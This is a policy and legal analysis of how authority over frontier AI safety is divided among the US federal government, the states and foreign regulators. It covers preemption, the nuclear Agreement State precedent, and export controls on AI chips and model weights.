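# Which frontier AI safeguards only a national government can provide

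## Who can regulate frontier AI developers, and under what powers

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Lawmakers commonly set the threshold for frontier AI at 10^26 computing operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses that figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

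Governments are concerned about frontier AI models because people could use them to break into computer networks or help make biological weapons, and because a model with access to a company's systems may do things its operators never wanted. Someone has to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run it) from theft, hear employees' concerns and, in a serious case, stop a release. Each of these jobs is a safety function, whether the developer, a national government, a US state or a foreign regulator does it. A public body's options for each depend on its legal powers and where the developer is.

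### Why location matters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in northern California, and they keep many of their staff and much of their computing in the United States. But Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and several other strong developers are Chinese.

A government can generally search an office, seize equipment or compel a witness only on its own territory. Elsewhere it has to use its control over something the company wants, usually access to customers. A court in California can order a company based there to stop training a model. A European authority can forbid the company to sell that model in Europe, but the company can still train it, use it internally and sell it elsewhere, unless the loss of the European market persuades it not to. Two governments can therefore physically enforce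 their orders against a leading American developer, the federal government and the government of the state where the developer is based, and they have quite different legal powers.

### Federal powers and the police power

The US Constitution gives the federal government only the powers it lists. Congress may "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States", raise armies, and tax and spend. The commerce power alone covers most of what a frontier developer does, from selling subscriptions across state lines to shipping hardware abroad. The president commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy. Those roles, and statutes that build on them, give the president authority to decide which information is secret and who may see it.

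A president cannot write general law for private companies. An executive order directs federal agencies and must rest on the Constitution or existing statutes. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for examining powerful models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Congressional Research Service, describes the order as part of a federal approach built largely on voluntary evaluations and agencies' existing authorities.

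Congress could replace that approach with binding law, but it had passed no comprehensive AI statute as of the start of December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Congress and the president may also want different things. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a new AI statute will need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

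States hold the police power, which is the general authority to govern, including the authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's description of it as a power that the states possess and the federal government does not. A state legislature that wants to make a developer publish its safety plans or to forbid retaliation against employees needs neither a specific grant of power in the US Constitution nor federal permission. But states lack the federal government's powers over war, borders and secrets. They have no foreign intelligence service and no authority to classify information. The Constitution also forbids them to make treaties and, without the consent of Congress, to tax imports or exports.

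*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) considers which level of government should regulate frontier developers, as distinct from which level legally can. It starts from a rule of thumb in economics that each issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Under that rule, model development belongs with the federal government. A few firms spend enormous sums up front on a nearly uniform product and then sell it everywhere at low extra cost, so one state's rule affects customers in all the others. The federal government is also better placed to hire specialists and already employs weapons experts. Nuclear power safety is handled this way, by a single federal regulator that keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant.

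State politicians do not much dispute this. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern the uses of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. But a good case for federal action has no effect if Congress fails to act. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that a state may step in where gridlock makes a national rule implausible, sometimes in the hope of forcing the federal government to act. California's frontier law, signed a few weeks after they wrote, addresses the kind of risk that, by their argument, the federal government should handle.

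### When federal law displaces state law

A state can regulate a developer only as long as federal law does not prevent it. The Constitution's supremacy clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. The resulting displacement of state law is called preemption, and Adkins and colleagues distinguish different kinds.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that federal law overrides state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court therefore stopped states from enforcing their own guidelines on fare advertising.

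Courts can infer field preemption even when a statute doesn't expressly preempt state law. They do so where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Arizona made it a state crime to break the federal rule that foreign nationals carry registration papers. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in 2012, even though it only repeated an existing federal requirement.

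Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Sometimes it is impossible to obey both. For example, patients could not sue generic-drug makers under state law for missing warnings, because federal law forbade those makers to change their labels on their own. In other cases, the state law interferes with a federal purpose. Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, and the Supreme Court held that this undercut a federal sanctions law that gave the president discretion over how much pressure to apply. Massachusetts lost even though it shared the federal government's goal, so any state that attaches conditions to dealings with a foreign country risks having its law preempted too.

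Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Under floor preemption, a federal minimum overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. The federal hazardous-waste statute works roughly this way, since it lets states impose more stringent requirements. Courts sometimes treat a federal standard as a ceiling too. In a case about airbags, the Supreme Court read federal car-safety rules this way because regulators had wanted manufacturers to be free to choose among several restraint systems. If a federal AI standard does not specify whether it is also a ceiling, judges will have to decide what Congress intended.

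Two further rules favour the states, though neither is very firm. Courts have often presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' police power unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 several appeals courts have dropped it where a statute contains an express preemption clause. The second rule is that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not simply command the states to stop legislating. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress must create a federal scheme governing private conduct before it can displace state law. Their reading may demand more than the rule requires in practice. The airline statute satisfies the rule because it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of most state rules, and Congress could probably word an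 AI statute the same way.

All of this requires federal law, normally a statute or a regulation made under one. Up to late November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

### When Congress is silent

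Even where no federal statute exists, states may not unduly restrict interstate commerce. The Supreme Court infers this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from the Constitution's grant of commerce power to Congress. Its core is a ban on protectionism. Arizona, for instance, could not require growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state when they could do so more cheaply in a neighboring state.

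A harder case is a state law that treats everyone alike but mostly makes people in other states pay. In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, which forbids the sale in California of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states would carry most of the cost, and their trade associations sued. They asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt one in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Short of purposeful discrimination, a state may exclude goods from its market if it fairly judges them harmful to its citizens' interests.

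Applied to AI, the ruling suggests that a state may set terms for offering a model to its residents, regardless of where the developer trained it, as long as local and out-of-state companies face the same terms. California's position is stronger because much of the conduct it wants to regulate takes place there.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the openings that the pork case left for challenging state laws. Under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought judges could do the weighing the test requires, but the farmers lost because no majority held both views. The Court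 also did not decide what to do when two states impose contradictory requirements.

AI developers could make more of these openings than pig farmers did. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that a farmer could adapt, keep a separate herd for California, or leave the California market. A developer can meet a disclosure rule with little burden by posting one public document. A state rule on how to train the model would be a greater burden, since nobody trains a separate frontier model for each state. Transparency laws therefore look fairly safe on this ground, while laws that dictate a model's design look much less safe. The Justice Department announced a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, as Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes.

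### Governments and bodies abroad

American preemption rules do not bind foreign governments. A foreign government may regulate what happens on its own soil, including work at laboratories and data centres, and may set conditions for selling in its market. How useful these powers are depends on what kind of body holds them.

An allied national government with its own intelligence services comes closest to having the US government's full set of tools. The United Kingdom can classify information, vet the people who handle it and exchange secrets with the United States. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the US government was still far from matching the institute's technical capacity. But if an American company broke its agreement and stopped cooperating, the institute could not order it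 to hand over a model.

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, is a supranational regulator that applies one body of law across 27 countries. It can demand documents from any developer that offers its models in the EU, and can fine it, wherever the company has its headquarters. But the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission has no army, and it has to judge a developer's account of a model's dangers without an intelligence service of its own to check it.

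International forums have less power than either, because they cannot penalize a company that ignores their recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions about it. Governments can borrow from these texts when they write their own laws, and a shared definition of a serious incident, for example, would save a lot of trouble.

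The main instruments aimed at frontier developers in December 2026 come from three US states, the EU and the president. One of them, New York's RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Instrument | What it is | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State statute on safety disclosure and incident reports | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
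| New York RAISE Act | State statute on safety disclosure and incident reports | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute on frontier developers | Bill of the 2025–2026 General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU regulation that the European Commission enforces | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
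| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order on voluntary pre-release access and classified cyber testing | Signed June 2, 2026; agencies' framework due August 1, 2026 |

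## What it takes for one government to stand in for another

California, New York and the European Commission have already taken on part of what a national AI regulator might do. Whether they could take on more depends on the safety function, because stopping a dangerous release requires very different powers from making a developer publish its safety plan.

A safeguard has no substitute if, once the national government stops providing it, no state, foreign or international body could perform the same function well enough. A substitute can be imperfect, so British testers would count as one if they would catch most of the dangerous abilities that American testers would catch. A substitute must also be ready in time, because a body that needs three years to hire its first specialists offers no protection against a model due out next month.

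The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the function. By definition, only the US government can issue an American export licence. But the licence is meant to keep certain goods from certain recipients, and another country that makes or ships those goods may be able to do that under its own law. If the description is too broad, a government can seem easier to replace than it is. "Testing", for example, covers both a published exam and an exercise built on secret intelligence, and many bodies could run the exam but not the exercise.

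### Law, means and efficiency

People who say that a task belongs to the national government often conflate three claims. The first is that the law allows nobody else to do it. The Constitution forbids a state to make a treaty, even if the state could negotiate a good one. The second is that nobody else has the means to do it. No law stops California from trying to identify the foreign hackers targeting a developer's model weights, but it has no spies or intercepted messages to work from. The third is that others could do the job, but the national government would do it better or more cheaply.

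Another government can provide a safeguard in place of the national government unless the law prevents it or it lacks the means. Efficiency is a reason to prefer a federal regulator when one is available, but not to go without any regulator when Congress fails to create one. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue for federal rules on model development mostly on grounds of efficiency, and they think of a state's authority as shrinking by degrees as a market becomes more national, "not as turning on or off completely". They also note that a single expert regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics accuse the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of slowing innovation more than safety justifies.

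Legal barriers can disappear as soon as Congress changes a statute or a court interprets one differently. A lack of means takes money, people and time to fix, if it can be fixed at all. But the line between means and efficiency isn't always clear. If no qualified engineer would take the job at a state salary, a state can't test frontier models in practice, even if it could in principle.

### Five inputs

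One way to find out whether a function has a substitute is to list what the function needs and see who has it. Five inputs cover most cases in frontier AI:

- Legal authority is the right to give orders that courts will enforce.
- Secret information includes intelligence about adversaries and classified knowledge of how weapons work.
- Reach is the practical ability to make an order stick, physically (by seizing servers) or legally (through fines or exclusion from a market).
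- Buying power is the ability to get a developer to accept conditions in return for a contract.
- Cooperation is whatever the developer gives voluntarily, such as early access to a model and time with the engineers who built it.

Few functions need all five. For each input that a function does need, the questions are whether anyone besides the national government holds it, whether the national government could hand it over, and whether it could withhold it. For the United States, the general answers look like this:

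| Input | Who else holds it | Can Washington hand it over? | Can Washington withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | States, through the police power; foreign governments, under their own law | Yes, if Congress passes a statute | From states, through preemption; not from foreign governments |
| Secret information | Allied intelligence services, in part | Yes, to people it clears | Yes, apart from what allies collect themselves |
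| Reach over the developer | The developer's home state; countries where it has offices or customers | Only in part, since much of it depends on location | From states, largely through preemption; from foreign governments, only by political pressure |
| Buying power | States and foreign governments, with their own budgets | In part, through grants | Its own contracts, yes; other buyers' contracts, only in part |
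| The developer's cooperation | Any body the developer chooses to work with | No | Only by putting pressure on the developer |

Another government can most securely take over a federal safeguard when it already has everything the work requires and Washington can't take any of it away. European rules for models on sale in Europe come close to this, although Washington can threaten trade retaliation. State laws are less secure because Congress could preempt them. If the other government lacks something Washington could provide, it can take over only if federal officials agree to help, and they may be the same officials who just abandoned the safeguard. If Washington alone has something the work requires and can't or won't share it, no other government can take over.

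The inputs also have to come together in one place. Britain has secret intelligence but cannot compel a Californian company, and California is in the opposite position. The two would have to work together, but a government that receives another's secrets is usually not allowed to pass them on.

One input can sometimes make up for the lack of another. UK AISI, for example, lacks legal authority, so it relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. This works until a developer has a reason to refuse a test, which may well be when the test matters most.

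### The test applied to nuclear power

Federal and state governments have divided authority over nuclear power for seventy years. The federal government had a monopoly on the technology until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences.

In 1976, California suspended approval of new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium, and lost in the Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983). Under Justice White's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), the federal government has complete control of radiological safety. The states keep their traditional authority to decide whether they need more electricity, what type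 of plant should generate it, where to build the plant and what customers pay.

California had argued that even if it couldn't regulate a reactor's safety, it could refuse new reactors until the federal government satisfied its safety concerns. The Court rejected this because Congress had reserved the whole field of nuclear safety for the federal government, apart from a few powers expressly given to the states. The moratorium survived because California also offered an economic reason for it. With nowhere to send spent fuel, storage pools would fill up and reactors might have to shut down, which made nuclear power a risky investment. The utilities replied that related California measures were plainly about safety. The Court declined to search for the state's true motive and accepted its economic reason.

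The same moratorium would therefore have been void if California had justified it on safety grounds. The law professor Tarlock (1983) approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving so little useful guidance on preemption. The criticism seems fair, since a legislature that has read the opinion can state a reason the Court accepts.

The Court also accepted that promoting nuclear power was a primary purpose of the Act. But it said Congress had not wanted to promote it "at all costs", and had left the states enough authority to slow or even stop nuclear development for economic reasons. If that undercut a national goal, it was up to Congress to fix it. The country still has no permanent repository for its nuclear waste, which has grown to more than 95,000 metric tons, according to The Spokesman-Review's *5 states strike nuclear deals with feds*.

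Economic powers, however, give a state only coarse control. California could use them to block a reactor but not to require a safer one. The state was physically able to enforce safety rules at any plant on its soil and lacked only the legal authority to do so.

Congress has let states take on that authority for some nuclear work. Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and factories, drilling companies and universities use them too. Since 1959, the federal regulator, now the NRC, has been able to hand the licensing of many of these materials to any state that signs an agreement with it. These Agreement States issue the licences, carry out inspections and enforce the rules, while the NRC retains authority over every commercial reactor, according to its *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. When Connecticut joined in 2025, it assumed responsibility for 104 licences but not for the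 two Millstone reactors, as Nuclear News reported in *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025). In March 2026, Agreement States had jurisdiction over 14,916 of the country's 16,740 materials licences, or 89%, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). Indiana became the 41st Agreement State that September.

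Federal law can reserve a function to the national government while states carry out most of it. Handing over the licensing of radioactive materials was fairly easy because the states mainly lacked legal authority. A hospital's radiation source isn't secret, and state inspectors can visit it. Many states also had experienced staff, since they already regulated X-ray machines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks a state's laws, procedures and staff before it signs an agreement, and then reviews the state's programme about every four years. Oversight of a frontier model would be harder to hand over if testing the model required classified intelligence, because the state would need access to that intelligence as well as legal authority.

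Delegation also gives states little protection against a change in national policy. Agreement States follow the NRC's standards, with some room to vary specific requirements, and the NRC is now loosening those standards. It has proposed dropping a fifty-year-old principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Edwin Lyman, a critic of the changes at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) that Indiana could not respond by protecting its workers more strictly. By the NRC's own description, states have slightly more room than Lyman suggests. On either account, the NRC still controls the main standards that Indiana will apply.

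Delegation helps more when the federal agency is absent. According to a notice on the NRC's *Agreement State Program* page, the agency had stopped normal operations because its funding had lapsed, though critical safety work and some priority projects would continue. A state with its own staff and budget could presumably have kept issuing licences.

States are in a better position on AI than California was on nuclear power, because Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government. A state can therefore say openly that its AI law is about safety. If Congress passed an AI statute modelled on the nuclear one, states might have to rely on their powers over land and electricity. They could use those powers to delay a data centre, but the developer could train its model in another state.

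### Does frontier AI belong to Washington by its nature?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that states lack authority over frontier AI even without such a statute. He put the case to a House subcommittee in his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) and again in an essay, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He argues that:

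- matters affecting the country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone;
- frontier AI is such a matter, because advances in AI threaten national security and economic stability;
- a state gains no authority over such a matter when the federal government does nothing about it.

If Frazier is right, regulating frontier models falls "squarely and exclusively" to the national government, even if that government never regulates them. No state could then stand in for the national government on the development of frontier models, whatever the state's skills or power over the developer.

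He supports the claim about stability with history. Under the Articles of Confederation, states undermined one another with conflicting rules, and Congress lacked the means to deal with emergencies. The founders wrote the Constitution partly to fix these problems. That history explains why the federal government received broad powers, but it doesn't show that the states lost theirs. The Constitution expressly takes a few powers away from the states and leaves many others shared. Frazier counts contagions among the emergencies that called for a stronger national government, yet governors issued most of the orders closing businesses during the Covid pandemic in 2020.

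Nuclear power is an even more awkward case for him. Few technologies matter more to national security, but federal control of nuclear safety came from a statute, and in 1983 the Supreme Court decided what California could do by looking at what Congress had enacted. High national stakes are a good reason for Congress to take over a subject, but they do not by themselves remove state power.

Frazier's main evidence for treating frontier AI as a national matter is the threat of biological weapons. He argues that AI has made them easier to build and use while defences have lagged, and he cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who found that the technical countermeasures rest on unfounded assumptions. This is a national danger, and countering it probably requires federal secrets for some of the work. But regulating frontier AI involves many separate functions, and a state law that protects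 engineers from being fired for reporting hazards does not interfere with national biodefence. Frazier himself would let states set procurement standards and require disclosure in particular contexts. If the countermeasures are as weak as he believes, that is a poor reason for everyone except Congress to wait.

Frazier worries that if each state could decide how far its own power extends where federal law is silent, the fifty states would keep testing the limits and quarrelling with one another. The usual reply is that states may protect their residents until Congress acts. States don't need federal permission to use their police power, and courts can already use the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down state laws that burden the rest of the country too heavily.

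Frazier could find some support in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), where the Supreme Court said that some subjects of commerce need a single national rule, so states cannot regulate them even when Congress has passed no law. But the Court upheld the state law on harbour pilots in that case, and modern courts usually look at the particular law's effects rather than its subject.

Congress can also step in when a state goes too far. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how, less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard. California fared better. Its limits on car emissions in the early 1960s helped bring about national standards, and when Congress overrode other states' rules in 1967, it let California seek a waiver. State action has sometimes led to a federal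 rule, though not always one the state would have wanted.

Frazier's stronger objection is that one state's law can bind people who had no vote on it. Because developers don't train a separate model for each state, one state's rule about training would change the product for the whole country. The objection is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan. When Frazier testified in September 2025, the state bills aimed at frontier developers were mostly about transparency, although New York's would also have barred releases that posed "unreasonable" risks.

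If California were kept out, other Americans would still have no say unless Congress acted. Until then, developers and foreign regulators such as the European Commission would make the decisions. The foreign regulators' rules can also change the models Americans use.

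## Export controls on chips and model weights

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. US controls on AI mainly cover the chips used to train and run frontier models and the machines used to make those chips. US states would find this safeguard especially hard to copy because the Constitution bars them from foreign trade policy, even where they have the practical power to interfere.

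### How US export control works

The system rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which set a policy of restricting exports that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Two Democrats in Congress quoted those words in a letter to the Trump administration about chip sales, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. The Act leaves most of the detail to the executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

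Whether a company needs an export licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive items into numbered categories, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Until November 2026, such chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country on a restricted list, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS decides each application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" means officials weigh each sale.

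BIS can also restrict a specific buyer or seller. Its Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that cannot be supplied with even many ordinary American goods without a licence. An is-informed letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without general rulemaking. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China and, in June 2026, to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

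Two further rules extend the meaning of an export. Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory that gives controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco has exported it to China. The foreign direct product rule controls a foreign-made item, even one that never enters the United States, if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip plant does, and a company that ignores the rule risks losing access to all three. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most AI chips, has nearly all of them made in Taiwan by TSMC, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would miss a chip sent straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a chip also stays under the foreign direct product rule after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

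### Controls on model weights

Model weights seem an obvious thing to control because a copy fits on a few hard drives and cannot be recalled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the control list, under number 4E091. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the rule, including the weights control, only in November 2026, though many accounts call the May 2025 announcement a rescission.

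The Commerce Control List no longer has a category specific to model weights. A developer can usually send weights to a data centre abroad without a licence, unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on the Entity List, the regulations forbid the intended use, or BIS has told the developer by letter that it needs a licence.

Even the old control would not have covered most uses of a model. Customers of a company like Anthropic send prompts over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology but that answering a prompt probably doesn't. BIS has said that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. This leaves room for distillation, in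 which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have copied abilities from its models this way.

Under the deemed-export rule, a control on model weights would also apply to employees in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

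### What the controls are for, and what critics dispute

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip and equipment rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military advantage. The related AI safety argument is broader. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. A government that controls their sale can limit how many developers not subject to its rules reach the frontier, and delay those that do. It can also make it harder for someone who has stolen a model's weights to run many copies.

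Critics reply that the controls push customers towards other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He sees the same thing happening with the Chinese company Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

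Supporters of the controls had expected less from Huawei. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said Huawei would probably make only 200,000 of its main AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He later argued that Huawei's gains came from a chip obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

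Huawei's growth is evidence against any claim that controls can permanently deny China AI chips. But shipment figures don't measure how powerful each chip is, and China had wanted its own chip industry for years before the controls, so the controls don't account for all of the growth. The satellite comparison is also imperfect, because European companies could already build most of a satellite in 1998, whereas Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign machines for the most advanced work. The controls probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them, but they do nothing to make those developers test their models.

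### Why states cannot copy them

California has plenty of practical power over Nvidia, whose headquarters are in Santa Clara, but several parts of constitutional law stand in the way.

The Import-Export Clause bars states from taxing exports, so a state could not copy the 25% payment that President Trump attached to some chip sales to China. The Constitution also bars federal export taxes, which may be why the federal government collects the money as an import tariff. The rules require chips for China to come to the United States first for testing, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

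A state might instead require a licence, which isn't a tax. That requirement would face the foreign Commerce Clause, the stricter version of the dormant Commerce Clause that applies to trade with other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a county tax on shipping containers that passed through the county's ports. The containers' Japanese owners already paid tax on them in Japan. The Court asked whether a state measure exposed foreign trade to double taxation and whether it stopped the federal government from "speaking with one voice" in commercial relations with foreign governments. A state would fail the second test if it refused a sale to China after Washington had approved it.

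The Court has since relaxed this test somewhat. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite protests from foreign governments, partly because Congress had known about the method and had not prohibited it. A state would struggle to use that argument for chips, since Congress has legislated on export licensing in detail.

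The foreign-affairs doctrine can invalidate a state law even where Congress has not legislated. Oregon restricted inheritance by people in countries that might confiscate the money, which in practice meant communist ones. Although the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the law did not unduly interfere with American diplomacy, the Court struck it down in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) because it led Oregon's judges to evaluate foreign governments. A state chip-licensing office would have to make similar judgments about which countries should receive American technology.

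*Zschernig* is old and the Supreme Court has seldom relied on it, so a state might persuade judges to read it narrowly. The state would still have to show that its rule didn't obstruct the federal export statute, and the Burma case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, makes that difficult.

Congress could remove these legal obstacles by authorizing states to license exports, much as it let them license radioactive materials. But catching a smuggler means tracing front companies and shipments through several countries. A state has no export officers abroad and little leverage over a government such as Malaysia's.

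### What a state can do at its own data centres

States have authority over buildings on their own soil. A state could require any data centre that holds a frontier model's weights to encrypt them, limit which employees can copy them, watch for unusually large outbound transfers and report break-ins, and it could send inspectors to check. These rules would make theft harder, which is part of the purpose of an export control on weights, and their justification is protecting people and property rather than foreign policy.

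A state could also require data centres to verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks do with theirs. The rule would have to treat all customers alike, because telling operators to turn away Chinese companies would invite the objections that defeated Oregon's inheritance law. Requiring operators only to report their chips and electricity use would be easier to defend. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

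State security rules would not stop a developer that chose to send its weights to a foreign partner. A developer could also avoid one state's strict rules by keeping its weights in another state, although this would cost more once it had built a large data centre. Several states with big clusters of data centres would therefore need similar rules.

### Dutch and Japanese control of chipmaking equipment

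Some foreign governments, unlike any US state, can use export controls to limit chipmaking abroad because their companies make equipment that chip plants need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply machines that coat, etch and clean the silicon. EU law leaves export licensing to the member states, so the Dutch government, not the European Commission, controls ASML's exports.

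The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands extended export licensing to some of ASML's older lithography machines, and Japan began licensing exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both acted under their own laws, though after American pressure. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two ASML models that Washington had been controlling because they contained American parts. This moved a safety function from one government to another, as Washington wanted.

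If Washington dropped its own equipment rules, Dutch and Japanese controls could still keep China from buying the chipmaking machines it would find hardest to replace, but important machines made by American companies would become available. More importantly, a ban on equipment affects how many chips China can make in future years. It can't stop the sale of a finished Nvidia chip that Washington has licensed, or keep weights stored in Texas from leaving the country.

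Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors, and South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory used with them. Either government could restrict sales to China under its own law. But chips for China now pass through the United States for testing, so Taiwan would have to refuse shipments to the United States to be sure of stopping them. Taiwan is unlikely to do that because it depends on the United States for its defence.

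The Dutch and Japanese governments have commercial reasons to relax their export controls, because China is a large customer for their companies. In Congress, the sponsors of the MATCH Act want to press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), so they evidently think current foreign rules leave gaps. Those gaps could widen without American pressure.

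### How Washington has used its authority

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. It was partly a response to Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips but were renting time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. BIS set the rule aside in May 2025 and did not replace it for eighteen months, and renting continued, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

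Export controls also became a bargaining tool. In July 2025 the administration lifted a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That September BIS closed a loophole in the Entity List by extending its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the change until November 10, 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

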